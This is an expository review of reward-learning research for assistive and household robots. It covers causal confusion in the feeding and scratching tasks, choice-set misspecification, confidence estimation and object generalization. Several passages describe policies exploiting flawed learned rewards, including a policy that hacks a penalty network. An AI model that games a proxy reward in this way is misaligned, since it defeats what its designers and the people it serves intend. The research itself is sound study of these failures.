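Here s₀ is the state the robot finds, and the sum runs over every past trajectory τ of the resident that could have ended in s₀. Suppose a vase stands in a narrow hallway, and a resident who didn't care about it would have a 10% chance of knocking it over each time she passed. After 20 passes, the probability that it is still standing would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If she takes care to avoid it, the probability is close to 100%. Finding the vase intact therefore raises the odds that she cares about it by a factor of about eight. A vase on a high shelf would survive either way, so the robot learns almost nothing from seeing it intact.

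Shah and colleagues tested this on small grid maps against two methods that penalize the robot for changing things. All three methods kept the robot from breaking a vase in its path. When the room also contained a moving toy train, one penalty method made the robot break the train immediately to keep it in place. The penalty methods also didn't help when the residents wanted something changed. In one test, the train was running and a battery was missing from the supply. The robot using Shah and colleagues' method inferred that someone wanted the train to keep running, so it fetched a new battery, even though its written reward covered only reaching a door.

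The method gave almost no weight to a vase far from any path the resident would have taken, so the robot walked over it. When the researchers removed the resident's starting position from the program's input, the program also considered paths that passed the vase, and the robot went around it.

These maps were small enough for the program to calculate every possible past. For larger problems, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, trained neural networks to simulate backwards from the present state. From a single snapshot of a simulated two-legged "cheetah" running forward, the method inferred a reward that led to a score of about 4,600, compared with about 13,200 for a policy trained on the true reward. A simpler method, which rewarded the cheetah for resembling the snapshot, scored about 6,500, and for running backward it scored more than twice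 as much as the full method. The full method did better on tasks that required balance. At keeping a pendulum upright, it scored about 300 from a single snapshot, against 6 for the simpler method and 1,000 for a policy trained on the true reward. It also came close to reproducing a skill in which the cheetah balances on its front leg, which the simpler method did not.

A robot that infers preferences from the state of a room can also get them wrong. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. They also point out that most spaces reflect the actions of several people, while their model assumes one. For the woman at the lunch table, the pills are out because she wants them there, and the dishes are out because she has just eaten. A robot that looks only at the table may well conclude that she wants both left there. Shah and colleagues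 added the inferred reward to the written one, with a weight tuned for each method. They suggest that a robot might do better to ask the resident when the two conflict.

### Hazards that no feature registers

In the wet-floor example, the robot has a feature for wet steps. If its camera software could instead output only "tile" or "carpet", it would label the mopped tile as tile. The posterior for tile is narrow because the designer tested plenty of it, so even the most cautious planner would send the robot straight through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this problem, writing that if the robot saw terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of these would come close to the true reward. The same problem arises when a person corrects a robot by pushing its arm and the robot has no feature for the reason behind the push.

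One option is to keep the raw sensor data, as in the lava experiment with 50 numbers, so that an unfamiliar surface at least looks unfamiliar to the robot. Another is to add the missing feature once somebody notices it is missing. In He and Dragan's method, the program adds a weight for the new feature and recomputes the posterior from all the rewards written so far. If none of the earlier rooms had a wet floor, though, the new weight starts at its prior, and the designer has to provide new evidence.

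The robot's conclusion about wet floors therefore depends entirely on the prior, which can be more informative than the one in the example. A large AI model could supply a prior that favors avoiding wet floors, though none of the experiments described here tried this.

### When caution leaves the robot idle

A planner that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids good things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Such a planner may also do nothing at all. Suppose the water stretches across the whole hall and delivering the towels earns 10 points. The direct route is worth 6, 4 or −2, depending on the true weight, and standing still is worth 0. The worst case for the direct route is −2, so the robot stays where it is.

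A worst-case comparison needs a reference point, a situation that counts as zero under every candidate reward, and the choice of this point partly determines the outcome. If it is the robot's starting state, the robot tends to stay put whenever the candidate rewards differ strongly. The researchers considered this desirable, but got better results by using the robot's average behavior in the designer's environment as the reference, which draws the robot toward familiar kinds of routes.

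Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) argue in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* that the right amount of caution depends on how much harm a mistake could do. A self-driving car should treat an unknown object on the road as a hazard, but a vacuum robot can be less cautious about a new floor pattern. Their method maximizes a weighted mix of the average outcome and the conditional value at risk, which is the average over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. In the flooded hall, the overall average is about 2.7 and the average over the worst third is −2. With a weight of λ on the first and 1 − λ on the second, the robot delivers the towels once λ exceeds about 0.43. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) adapts this approach to reinforcement learning with policy gradients. But someone has to choose λ, and the choice depends on the robot, since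 a spill that is harmless for a vacuum robot may not be for one that carries hot soup.

Worst-case training is also still in use. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train a policy to do well under the worst of all rewards that have a given correlation, r, with the proxy in the situations an existing reference policy visits. This amounts to maximizing the proxy minus a penalty for straying from those situations. The penalty's relative strength is √(1 − r²)/r, which is about 0.5 for a correlation of 0.9 and 2.3 for a correlation of 0.4. In situations the reference policy never visits, the correlation places no limit on the reward, so the worst case is arbitrarily bad.

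To keep this from making the policy too cautious, Liu and colleagues also tried assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. That version did best when the worst-case rewards used the same features, but did worse when they depended on features absent from its training. The method also has to recognize new situations. In two of the five simulated tasks, the network that does this flagged none under any policy, and the researchers suspect it may have missed some.

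Asking a person is often better than risking the water or standing still, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to be key. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) had a program ask the designer to choose between a few candidate rewards, picked to make the answer as informative as possible. Because the choices can involve suboptimal behavior, they reveal preferences that a single finished reward does not. In simulation, even small questions picked at random led to better results in new environments than the original method after as few as five answers. But the questions all concerned one training environment, and the researchers acknowledge that such questions cannot determine the weight of a feature missing from it. Questions about the dry apartment would not show the robot what to do about the water, so it would have to ask when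 it reached the hall.

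## A feeding robot and a scratching robot that learned the wrong reward

A reward learned from people's comparisons can be wrong about situations the comparisons don't cover. If every recording of a feeding robot shows the spoon in front of the patient's face, comparing the recordings gives no evidence about a spoon behind the head. The learned reward still assigns a value to that position, and if the value is high, reinforcement learning may find the position. Tien and colleagues produced this failure in simulation, even with more than 50,000 comparisons and no wrong answers. They call it causal confusion because the reward model relies on something that is merely correlated with what people want in the training data.

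### The simulated patient and her comfort

Two of their three main tasks come from *Assistive Gym*, a free simulator by Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues (2019). In its six tasks, a robot arm helps a person of average build who has either a tremor, weak joints or a limited range of motion. In the feeding task, the robot holds a spoon with small balls that stand for food and has to put them in the person's mouth without spilling. In the scratching task, it holds a small tool and has to reach a random point on the person's right arm and make small scratching motions there, pressing with less than 10 newtons, about the weight of one kilogram. In each attempt, the robot takes ten actions per second for 20 seconds.

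The built-in reward is the sum of a task reward and a comfort reward. For feeding, the task reward rises as the spoon approaches the mouth and when food goes in. The comfort reward subtracts points for up to seven things, and each task switches on the ones that apply to it:

| What costs points | Weight |
|---|---|
| Moving the tool fast | 0.25 |
| Pressing on the person away from the target | 0.01 |
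| Pressing near the target with more than 10 newtons | 0.05 |
| Spilling food or water on the person | 1 |
| Food or water entering the mouth at high speed | 1 |
| Clothing that presses on the body | 0.01 |
| High pressure from a large tool | 0.01 |

The weights multiply quantities in different units, so a larger weight doesn't necessarily mean a larger penalty. In addition to using penalties, the researchers limited the strength of the robots' motors to make high forces less likely.

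With this reward, the best of four commercial robot models succeeded in 88% of attempts to feed a simulated person who held still and 54% of attempts to scratch the person's itch. When the researchers trained the person to cooperate, for example by turning the arm so the robot could reach the underside, success rates rose to 99% for feeding and 68% for scratching.

### Accurate rewards and bad policies

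Tien and colleagues treated the built-in reward as the true reward and tested whether a program could recover it from comparisons between rollouts. They trained an expert policy on the true reward, then recorded rollouts while replacing its actions with random ones at probabilities from 0 to 100%, in steps of 20, so that the rollouts ranged from skilled to very poor. In each pair, the rollout with more true reward counted as preferred. The largest set had 324 rollouts, which make 324 × 323 / 2 = 52,326 pairs.

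A small neural network learned a reward from these pairs through the Bradley-Terry model, and a new policy trained on the learned reward for a million time steps. The researchers measured the network's accuracy on 1,770 pairs from 60 new rollouts, and the policy's success at the actual task:

| Task | Comparisons | Test accuracy | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
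| Feeding | 780 | 89.1% | 5.7% | 99% |
| Feeding | 7,140 | 96.0% | 43.7% | 99% |
| Feeding | 52,326 | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99% |
| Scratching | 780 | 86.9% | 0% | 97% |
| Scratching | 7,140 | 91.8% | 0.3% | 97% |
| Scratching | 52,326 | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97% |

Even the 60% figure overstates how well the feeding policy did. Its average true reward was −27, compared with 129 for the policy trained on the true reward. In the third task, Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to move its fingertip to a target. The learned reward was 96.6% accurate, but the policy trained on it succeeded 10% of the time, compared with 83% for the policy trained on the true reward.

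To find out whether the reward or the training was at fault, the researchers scored both policies with the learned reward. In the feeding task, the bad policy scored 277 and the good one 124. In the scratching task, the scores were about 17 and 10. If training had been at fault, the good policy would have scored higher. The fault was in the learned reward, which gave the bad policies higher scores than competent feeding or scratching.

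In the researchers' tests on a simulated cheetah, the training itself failed. The policy trained on the reward learned from the largest set of comparisons earned about 1,240 points of true reward, compared with 3,450 for a policy trained on the true reward. But the learned reward ranked the two policies correctly, assigning 816 points to the better one and only 191 to the one trained on it, so the researchers blame reinforcement learning for the poor result. This check requires a good policy to compare with, which they had because they knew the true reward. For a real feeding robot, recordings of a caregiver steering the arm might do instead.

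### Why the spoon went behind the head

The true reward for feeding uses the distance between the spoon and the mouth, which is never negative. The network instead receives the differences between their positions along three axes, which can be positive or negative. It therefore has to learn from the comparisons that overshooting the mouth by 10 cm is as bad as stopping 10 cm short.

The problem is easiest to see along a single axis. Let d be the number of centimeters by which the spoon is in front of the mouth, with negative values behind it. One candidate reward subtracts the absolute distance, as the true reward does, and the other subtracts d itself:

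| Position of the spoon | d | Reward from absolute distance | Reward from signed distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm in front | 30 | −30 | −30 |
| 10 cm in front | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm behind | −20 | −20 | +20 |

As long as the spoon stays in front of the face, the two candidate rewards give every rollout the same total. They therefore predict the same answer, with the same probability, for every comparison between these rollouts, and more such comparisons would not help tell them apart. Successful feeding always happens in front of the face, and recordings rarely show the spoon behind the head.

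Suppose the robot brings the spoon to the mouth halfway through a 200-step attempt. If it holds the spoon there, its total reward for the remaining 100 steps is 0 under either candidate. If it spends those steps with the spoon 20 cm behind the mouth, the total is −2,000 under the true reward but +2,000 under the signed version. In the experiment, the network learned something close to the signed version, and the policy moved the spoon into the patient's head and even behind it.

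Testing the learned reward on similar recordings would barely reveal this error. If one comparison in 100 included a spoon behind the head, and the learned reward got all of those wrong and the rest right, its accuracy would still be 99%. Reinforcement learning, however, searches for the behavior with the highest learned reward, which in this case lies in the region the comparisons left out.

The scratching robot failed differently because its learned reward put too much weight on the movements of two of the arm's joints. It kept the tool near the itch while turning the last section of its arm in circles. The Reacher arm folded up and spun because its reward network had learned a small bonus for speed from training data in which fast rotation was weakly correlated with high reward. If that bonus were 0.05 per unit of speed, it would add only 0.1 per step at a speed of 2, but 5 per step at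 a speed of 100.

### Finding the error with saliency maps

Tien and colleagues traced these errors with saliency maps, which show how strongly each input affects the reward. They ran a rollout through the reward network and, for every input x at every time step, computed the gradient ∂R/∂x, the rate at which the reward changes with x.

A correct feeding reward would have a gradient of −1 for d in front of the mouth and +1 behind it, since moving forward from there brings the spoon back toward the mouth. The signed version has a gradient of −1 everywhere. In the actual map, the gradient for this direction stayed nearly constant throughout the rollout, although it should have changed sign when the arm passed behind the head.

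The researchers made the map from a rollout of the policy trained on the learned reward. This choice matters because a constant gradient is correct when the spoon stays in front of the face, so a map made from such a recording would have looked fine.

They also plotted how much each input varied during the rollout, because a small gradient can add up to a large reward if the input covers a wide range. In the Reacher task, the gradients for the two joint speeds were small, but the speeds themselves varied enormously. The two plots together revealed the spinning more clearly than either would have alone.

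Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, had used the same kind of saliency map and described its limits. The gradient shows only how the reward responds to small changes in situations from the rollout, so they recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses and handmade inputs to test them. For the feeding robot, one could place the spoon 20 cm behind the head in the simulator and check whether the reward falls. This test doesn't require a trained policy, but someone has to think of checking that position.

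### Five things that affected the learned reward

Many of the network's inputs are irrelevant to the true reward. In the Reacher task, these distractors make up 8 of the 13 inputs, including the speeds that caused the spinning. Removing them improved the policy dramatically, and performance fell almost linearly with the number of distractors left in. In the feeding task, 21 of the 40 inputs are distractors, but removing them didn't help. The robot's failure there came from the input that gives the difference between the spoon's and mouth's positions, which every feeding reward needs.

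Making the network larger did not reliably help either. Performance improved steadily with size only on the feeding task with the largest set of comparisons, and larger networks did worse on the smallest sets. In one case, a larger network's reward was closer to the true reward on the training situations but further from it on those the new policy visited, as measured by EPIC distance, a way of comparing two rewards.

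The researchers next tested the effect of wrong answers by simulating people who choose according to the exponential model, who give slightly less weight to the early part of a rollout, who skip pairs in which both rollouts are bad, or who answer wrongly 10% of the time. All four behaviors made the policies much worse, while test accuracy stayed high. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than models trained on less data with 98.5% accuracy. Under the exponential model, fewer than 3% of answers were wrong, yet more comparisons made the policy worse. Collecting more data is therefore not a safe response to occasional mistakes if the recordings all have the same gap.

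Hiding information from the reward model had an especially large effect. In one version of the feeding task, the reward model could not observe what happened to the food. The resulting policy moved the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded in only 4% of attempts. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded in 99%, even though it could not observe the food either. The reward model therefore needed information about the food to learn what counts as feeding, although the policy did not need it to feed someone. A designer who gives the reward model only the inputs that the policy needs may leave out the ones that define success.

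In the same experiment, a reward learned with all the information led to 97% success, compared with 60% in the main results. Success at feeding apparently depends a good deal on the details of the setup, and 60% is not a fixed limit of the method.

The scratching task was hard for another reason. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the skin near the itch, has moved a minimum distance since the last contact, and doesn't press too hard. The network's inputs included everything needed to compute this, such as the tool's previous position and force. It still failed with more data, a larger network, no distractors and perfect answers. Performance rose sharply only when the researchers added an input indicating whether the robot had just scratched. They suspect that the network picks up simple patterns that hold throughout a rollout and misses rules that combine several inputs and apply only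 at certain moments. The saliency map fits this explanation, since the gradients for scratching stayed roughly constant over time. But the added input already does the hardest part of the computation, and for many household tasks nobody has written code to detect the equivalent event.

### More recordings, more questions, and reasons

Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the feeding robot's success rate from 6% to 60%, but the additional recordings came from the same mixture of expert and random actions. The researchers also tried recording a policy at different stages of its training, which did not make a significant difference.

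Showing people what the new policy does and asking for more comparisons is not always enough to fix the problem. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers recorded ten rollouts of the latest policy after each round of training and compared them with one another and with the original recordings. They added the answers to the data and updated both the reward and the policy. After 50 rounds, the test error was very low, but the policy still did badly. The experiment tried only one schedule of updates, so other schedules might work.

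They also tried to keep the policy near familiar situations. They trained a second network to distinguish situations in the training data from those the policy visited, and penalized the policy for situations that this network classed as unfamiliar. Performance got even worse. The second network stayed fixed while the policy trained, and the researchers concluded that the policy had exploited that network's errors too, so the penalty had only added another proxy reward to hack.

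Asking better questions may help more. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six small grid worlds with misleading clues. In three of them, the program carries a glass of water, which ripples while the program moves and calms when it stops. Recordings usually end with the program standing still at its goal, so a reward model can learn to reward calm water, which the program can produce by stopping anywhere.

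Their method picks the recording whose rank would be most informative for the reward model, and has a simulated person place it in a ranked list of all the recordings so far. Placing a new recording in a list of 100 takes about seven questions, because each answer halves the range. Its place then implies how it compares with all 100. In a world with a strip of lava, the average true return rose from 8.7 to 17.7, mainly because fewer of the five training runs relied on the wrong clue. Two methods that chose informative questions about separate pairs often did no better than ordinary comparisons. The statistical evidence is weak, though, and the method made little difference in two of the six worlds. It may also be sensitive to mistakes, since one wrong answer can misplace a recording and produce many wrong comparisons.

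People can also explain their choices. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, attached a short reason to each answer, such as "the cube is larger". A trainable network turns each rollout into a list of numbers, φ, and a language model turns the reason into a list of the same length, ψ. The method then splits φ into a part that points in the direction of ψ and a remainder:

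φ_reason = (φ·ψ / ψ·ψ) ψ

φ_rest = φ − φ_reason

If φ is (3, 4) and ψ is (1, 0), then φ_reason is (3, 0) and φ_rest is (0, 4). Training adjusts the network so that φ_reason accounts for the person's choice. The stricter of two versions also pushes the reward from φ_rest toward the same value for both rollouts, so that a feature such as color can't explain the choice.

A simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes, which was always red in two tasks and blue in the other two. The researchers swapped the colors after training. A reward model trained only on camera images of the picking-up task then chose correctly in 17% of comparisons, far worse than guessing, so it had mostly learned to choose by color. Training on all four tasks raised the figure to 53%, and adding reasons for the answers raised it to 96%. In a version without images, a model given reasons for only a quarter of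 the answers still reached 78% accuracy on the picking-up task, compared with 54% for a model trained on that task without reasons.

Reasons help if they distinguish between explanations that fit the data. "The cube is larger" rules out color as the explanation. "The spoon is closer to the mouth" would probably not have corrected the feeding robot's reward, because in front of the face it is consistent with both signed and absolute distance. To distinguish the two, someone would have to show the reward model a spoon behind the head or mention one in a reason. Hwang and colleagues generated all their answers and reasons automatically and worked only in simulation. They acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy or costly to collect.

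### How far the results reach

Tien and colleagues chose their three main tasks because causal confusion occurs in them, so the results don't show how common it is. They also tested a simulated moon lander, which failed with every amount of data, and a simulated cheetah, for which the learned reward was clearly wrong only with the smallest set of comparisons. The cheetah probably did better because its true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which is one of the inputs.

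No people took part. The answers came from the true reward, and even the simulated mistakes followed simple formulas. A real caregiver would get tired and might care about things the built-in reward leaves out, but she would also object as soon as she saw a spoon behind a patient's head. The simulated patient could not object. Failures caused by a patient's own movements are a further problem.

Even policies trained on the built-in reward had faults that the simulator had not revealed. In *Assistive VR Gym*, Erickson, Gu and Kemp (2020) had eight people interact with the simulated robots in virtual reality, where a bad policy could not hurt them, and found significant and unexpected shortcomings in the policies originally released with Assistive Gym. A 99% success rate under the "true" reward therefore applies only to simulated patients, and real patients may fare worse.

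Newer simulators include more varied patients. For *Assistax*, Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues (2026) trained 630 simulated patients per task, with different disabilities and different preferences about force, speed and repeated contact. Comfort makes up 40% to 50% of the highest reward available at each step. Robots did worse with patients whose combination of preferences had not appeared in training, but the gap shrank considerably when the training patients resembled the test patients. *Assistax* gives the robot each patient's preferences as numbers, whereas a robot in a real home would have to learn them from the patient's behavior and answers.

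## Rewards learned from demonstrations when the objects change

Instead of comparing recordings, a person can show the robot what to do. But the robot can easily misread a demonstration, because it has to guess what else the person could have done and why they didn't. Suppose a woman guides a robot's arm around her laptop as it carries a full cup of coffee across her desk. She wants to keep the coffee away from anything it could ruin. The robot has to infer from her path a reward that still makes sense when a phone has replaced the laptop.

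### Options the person never had

The exponential model of choice divides by a sum over every path the person could have taken, but the robot sees only the path she took and has to assume which others were available. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, call the available options the choice set. They give the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because she doesn't notice the cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes she saw both infers that she prefers to pay more for fewer peanuts.

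Suppose the woman at the desk has a stiff shoulder that limits her to two paths, which pass 5 cm and 10 cm from the laptop. She takes the 10 cm path. The robot assumes she was choosing among 10, 30 and 50 cm, so it treats her path as the closest one available. Let the reward be w times the distance in units of 10 cm, with β = 1. Under the robot's model, her choice has a probability of e¹/(e¹ + e³ + e⁵), or about 1.6%, if she wants distance (w = 1), and about 87% if she wants closeness (w = −1). The robot therefore concludes, at odds of about 55 to 1, that she wants the coffee near the laptop. If it had used her two real options, the odds would have been about 1.6 to 1 in favor of distance.

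Freedman and colleagues sort such mistakes into five classes. They tested each class with 24 cases on four grid maps with lava. A simulated person gave the best demonstration available to her, and the robot inferred the weights for lava and time spent from it. Regret is the reward lost compared with a robot that has a correct list of the person's options, so it is negative when the mistake helps.

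| Class | The robot's list contains | Who has the best option | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Only some of the person's options | Both | 0.04 |
| A2 | All of the person's options and others | Both | −0.04 |
| A3 | Some of the person's options and others | Both | −0.001 |
| B2 | All of the person's options and others | Only the robot's list | 0.228 |
| B3 | Some of the person's options and others | Only the robot's list | 2.059 |

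Most mistakes did no harm, and the median regret was zero in every class. The desk example belongs to B3, where the highest regret was 24.7 points, compared with 1.6 in B2 and 1.2 in A3. B3 is the only class where the person's choice can be the worst option on the robot's list, which makes the robot learn the opposite of the person's preferences. In one such case, the person chose the better of two bad routes through lava. That route was the longest on the robot's list and had the most lava, so the robot concluded that she liked long routes and lava.

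Freedman and colleagues suggest erring on the side of a long list, which makes B3 less likely. At the desk this helps only a little. Adding the 5 cm path to the robot's list lowers the odds in favor of the wrong conclusion from 55 to 1 to about 23 to 1. To avoid that conclusion, the robot would need to know about her shoulder. It gets a clear warning only if she does something that isn't on its list, and it can then fall back on a safe routine.

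The team drew most of the lists at random, so the averages don't show how often each mistake would occur with real people. In one test with a more realistic bias, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot assumed she had also considered one that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. This small difference led to a regret of 0.67.

### A reason the robot has no feature for

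Even with the right list of paths, the robot can explain the woman's choice only through the features it has. Bayes' rule shifts probability between the candidate rewards but doesn't show whether any of them is right. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) address this by having the robot estimate β, which programmers usually fix in advance, along with the weights. They treat β as the robot's confidence that its features can explain what the person did.

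Suppose there are three possible paths, worth 0, −1 and −2 under some set of weights. If the woman takes the best one, a β of 3 gives her choice a probability of 95% and a β of 0 gives it 33%, so the high value fits better. If she takes the worst one, a β of 3 gives it only 0.2%, so the low value fits better. The robot makes this comparison for 19 sets of weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, using 1,500 sampled paths to represent all the possible ones. If her path looks nearly ideal under one set of weights, the robot assigns most of the probability to that set with a high β. If it looks poor under all of them, the robot spreads the probability across every set at the lowest values of β. All the sets need to have the same overall size, because doubling the weights and halving β would predict the same choices.

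Twelve people guided a real Jaco arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to a table, across a laptop. The robot's features covered speed, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When the researchers asked people to protect the laptop, the robot learned the right weights with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they asked people to keep the coffee away from their own bodies, which none of the robot's features measured, its confidence was appropriately low for every set of weights.

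The method failed when the researchers changed the starting position. Some paths that avoided the person's body now also stayed clear of the laptop, which made the robot confident that the person cared about the laptop. Other people took the shortest path around their bodies and ignored the laptop. Pooling all 12 demonstrations lowered the robot's confidence again, although the robot still slightly favored the laptop explanation.

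People can also correct a robot by pushing its arm while it works, which requires a much faster estimate:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

Here u is the person's push, u\* is the weakest push that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount, k is the number of values that describe a push, and λ reflects how much the person minds the effort. If the robot's only feature is distance from the table and the person pushes straight down, u is close to u\* and confidence is high. If she twists the cup upright, she changes the distance only by accident, and most of her effort seems wasted. If her push has strength 10 and 9 would have been enough, the difference of squares is 19. If 3 would have been enough, the difference is 91 and confidence is almost five times lower.

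To interpret these values, the researchers recorded pushes from 12 other people and knew the purpose of each push. The robot uses these recordings to estimate the probability that a new push concerns one of its features, and changes its weights less when that probability is low.

In the final study, 12 people corrected the arm when it carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. The robot had the relevant feature in half of the tasks. When the feature was missing, estimating confidence led to significantly lower regret than taking every push at face value, but when the robot had the feature, there was no significant difference. With confidence estimation, participants also noticed fewer unwanted changes to things the robot already did correctly, but they did not rate the robot as significantly better at the task. This is consistent with how the method works, since it stops the robot from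 learning a wrong lesson about height but can't teach it to keep the cup upright.

Bobu and colleagues suggest that an assistive robot could ignore pushes it can't explain and carry on. That seems unwise when the robot is close to a person, who may be pushing the arm away from her face. It is safer for the robot to stop and ask, which Bobu and colleagues suggest for shared tasks.

The method also becomes less useful as the robot's set of possible rewards grows. A flexible neural network can fit some reward to almost any single demonstration, so ruling out the wrong rewards would take many varied demonstrations. Low confidence can result from a missing feature or from a person who doesn't choose the way the exponential model assumes, and the method can't distinguish between the two.

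### Which models of people tolerate mistakes

No model of human choice is exactly right, so it matters how wrong one can be before the learned reward becomes useless. In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) summarize a mathematical analysis of when a program that assumes one model of behavior will still learn an acceptable reward from a person who follows another, given unlimited data. They use two standards for an acceptable reward. The looser one requires the learned reward to have the same best policies as the true reward. The stricter one requires it to rank all policies in the same order, which matters because training rarely finds the best policy.

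| Model | What it assumes about the person | Tolerance for errors in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | Always acts in the best way | Very low |
| Maximal causal entropy | Trades reward against keeping her behavior as random as possible | In between |
| Boltzmann rationality | Chooses better actions with exponentially higher probability | At least moderate |

None of the three is robust to a wrong discount factor, the number γ by which a reward is multiplied for each step of delay. Suppose delivering the coffee is worth 10 points, and takes two steps past the laptop or 12 steps around it. With γ at 0.9, the delivery is worth 8.1 points by the short path and 2.8 by the long one. If the woman takes the long path, avoiding the laptop must be worth at least 5.3 points to her. A robot that assumes a γ of 0.99 calculates 9.8 and 8.9 points, so it concludes only that avoiding the laptop is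 worth at least 0.9 points to her. Programmers often choose γ somewhat arbitrarily, and it is hard to find out afterwards which value a person was using.

None of the models is robust to wrong dynamics either, meaning wrong assumptions about what each action leads to. A robot makes much the same mistake if it thinks a woman with a stiff shoulder could have moved the cup anywhere. Boltzmann rationality is therefore a reasonable default for people who choose a little oddly, but it doesn't protect against errors about what they can do. Skalse and Abate left more realistic models for later work, such as ones in which people give too much weight to the near future.

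### From "avoid laptops" to "protect electronics"

Now suppose the robot knows what the woman could have done, has a feature for the distance between the cup and the laptop, and has learned a large penalty for bringing them together. It will behave well at her desk. But the next day she asks it to carry a glass of water past her phone, and the learned reward has no meaningful value for either object. GIFT, the method of Amin and colleagues, keeps the old reward and changes the description of the new scene:

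1. The robot learns a reward from the demonstrations, here a weighted sum of features such as the distance between the cup and the laptop.
2. For each scene, the researchers pair the person's path with an ordinary one, such as the shortest path. A language model, GPT-4o, receives both as lists of feature values over time and proposes three motives for the difference, starting with the likeliest. Its instructions call for kinds of objects instead of particular ones, so it should answer "keep liquids away from electronics" and not "keep coffee away from the laptop".
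3. The language model groups the training objects by what matters for these motives. Each group gets a yes-or-no question. For the laptop, a suitable one would be whether water can damage it.
4. In a new scene, the language model matches each object to a training object with the same role, or labels it a distractor if it has none. In the experiments, it did this ten times and the most frequent answer counted.
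5. The robot scores each possible path as if the new objects were the old ones.

The new score is R(f(ξ′)), where ξ′ is a path in the new scene, f replaces its objects with their counterparts from the old scene, and R is the old reward. Here f maps the glass to the coffee cup and the phone to the laptop, so carrying the glass over the phone gets the same low score as carrying coffee over the laptop. A dry book has no counterpart, and the robot can carry it along the direct path.

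The researchers tested GIFT on four simulated tasks with more than 50 unseen objects. The robot had to keep liquids away from things that water damages, sweep paper items away from a spill, pack art supplies, and store valuables in a drawer. In each test, the method had to predict which of two paths the person would prefer, with 250 pairs per scene. The three baselines matched objects by similar appearance, by similar descriptions, or by using GPT-4o without the inferred motive.

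GIFT made the best predictions in all four tasks. It beat the next best method by 20% in the packing and drawer tasks, but by only 7% in the other two, including the one that matches the desk example, probably because the person's behavior has fewer plausible interpretations there. In the packing task, a backpack could be for art supplies or for reading material, and only the demonstrations show which.

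After training with a paintbrush, the baseline that matched objects by description wrongly rated a toothbrush as more similar to the paintbrush than modeling clay, which is an art supply. The baseline that matched by appearance made the same mistake with a broomstick. The researchers even gave both baselines the cutoff that worked best on the test objects. This reduced some errors but increased others, because no cutoff can accept the clay and reject the toothbrush if the toothbrush has the higher similarity.

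They also recreated two tasks with a real Franka arm and objects it had not seen in training. The learned reward had to rank four possible movements, each with a different object:

| Method | Pack art supplies | Store valuables |
|---|---|---|
| GIFT | Modeling clay | iPhone |
| Similar appearance | Dish scrubber | Paper ring |
| Similar description | Toothbrush | Digital clock |
| GPT-4o without the motive | Salt shaker | Hand sanitizer |

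On the project's website, Amin and colleagues show that when the motive changed from valuables to electronics, GIFT chose a headset and treated a valuable bracelet as a distractor. These examples show single choices, not success rates. Neither task on the real arm involved liquids.

Everything after step 2 depends on the motive. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the language model may choose a motive at the wrong level of generality, and that GIFT does not estimate its confidence or abstain when its confidence is low. They did not test the effects of a wrong motive, but the steps imply them. If the model chooses "keep coffee away from laptops", the glass of water and the phone both become distractors, and the robot would carry the water over the phone. If it chooses "keep drinks away from valuables", the robot would make an unnecessary detour around a gold bracelet but not avoid a cheap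 radio.

The researchers checked that the inferred motives were closer in wording to the correct motives than a generic motive was. But "keep coffee away from laptops" and "keep liquids away from electronics" are also similar in wording, so this check could miss the difference between them. The researchers also proved that, under a smoothness assumption, replacing the objects changes a path's score by at most a constant times the total dissimilarity between the new scene and its stand-in. However, the inferred motive defines that dissimilarity, so the proof does not protect against a wrong motive. The experiments also gave the language model correct names for all the objects, which a camera in a cluttered home may not provide.

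### When the cup is empty

A robot can safely carry an empty cup over the laptop, but the word "cup" doesn't show whether it is empty. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) describes a similar case in which a robot can pass close to a stove when it is off but should avoid it when it is hot. The person's preference for safety stays the same and only the importance of distance from the stove changes, so the method keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the features.

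Each adjusted feature φ′ depends on the original feature and on everything else in the scene. For example, the adjusted distance to the laptop should fall as a full cup approaches the laptop, but stay the same wherever an empty cup is.

To learn these adjustments, the robot shows a person two scenes and asks in which one it respects the laptop better, allowing "equally" as an answer. It then uses the Bradley-Terry model to turn the answers into values for φ′. The robot can reuse the learned adjustments for other tasks and other weights.

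In simulated tasks with a block, a cup and a utensil, the method needed a tenth as many preference questions as the baselines to learn an equally accurate reward. The baselines learned features and preferences together from comparisons of whole scenes. After five to ten questions, the method was up to 15% more accurate than the baselines. These counts exclude the 100 to 300 questions that every method received beforehand to learn its features. The advantage shrank when context affected all three features in a task instead of one.

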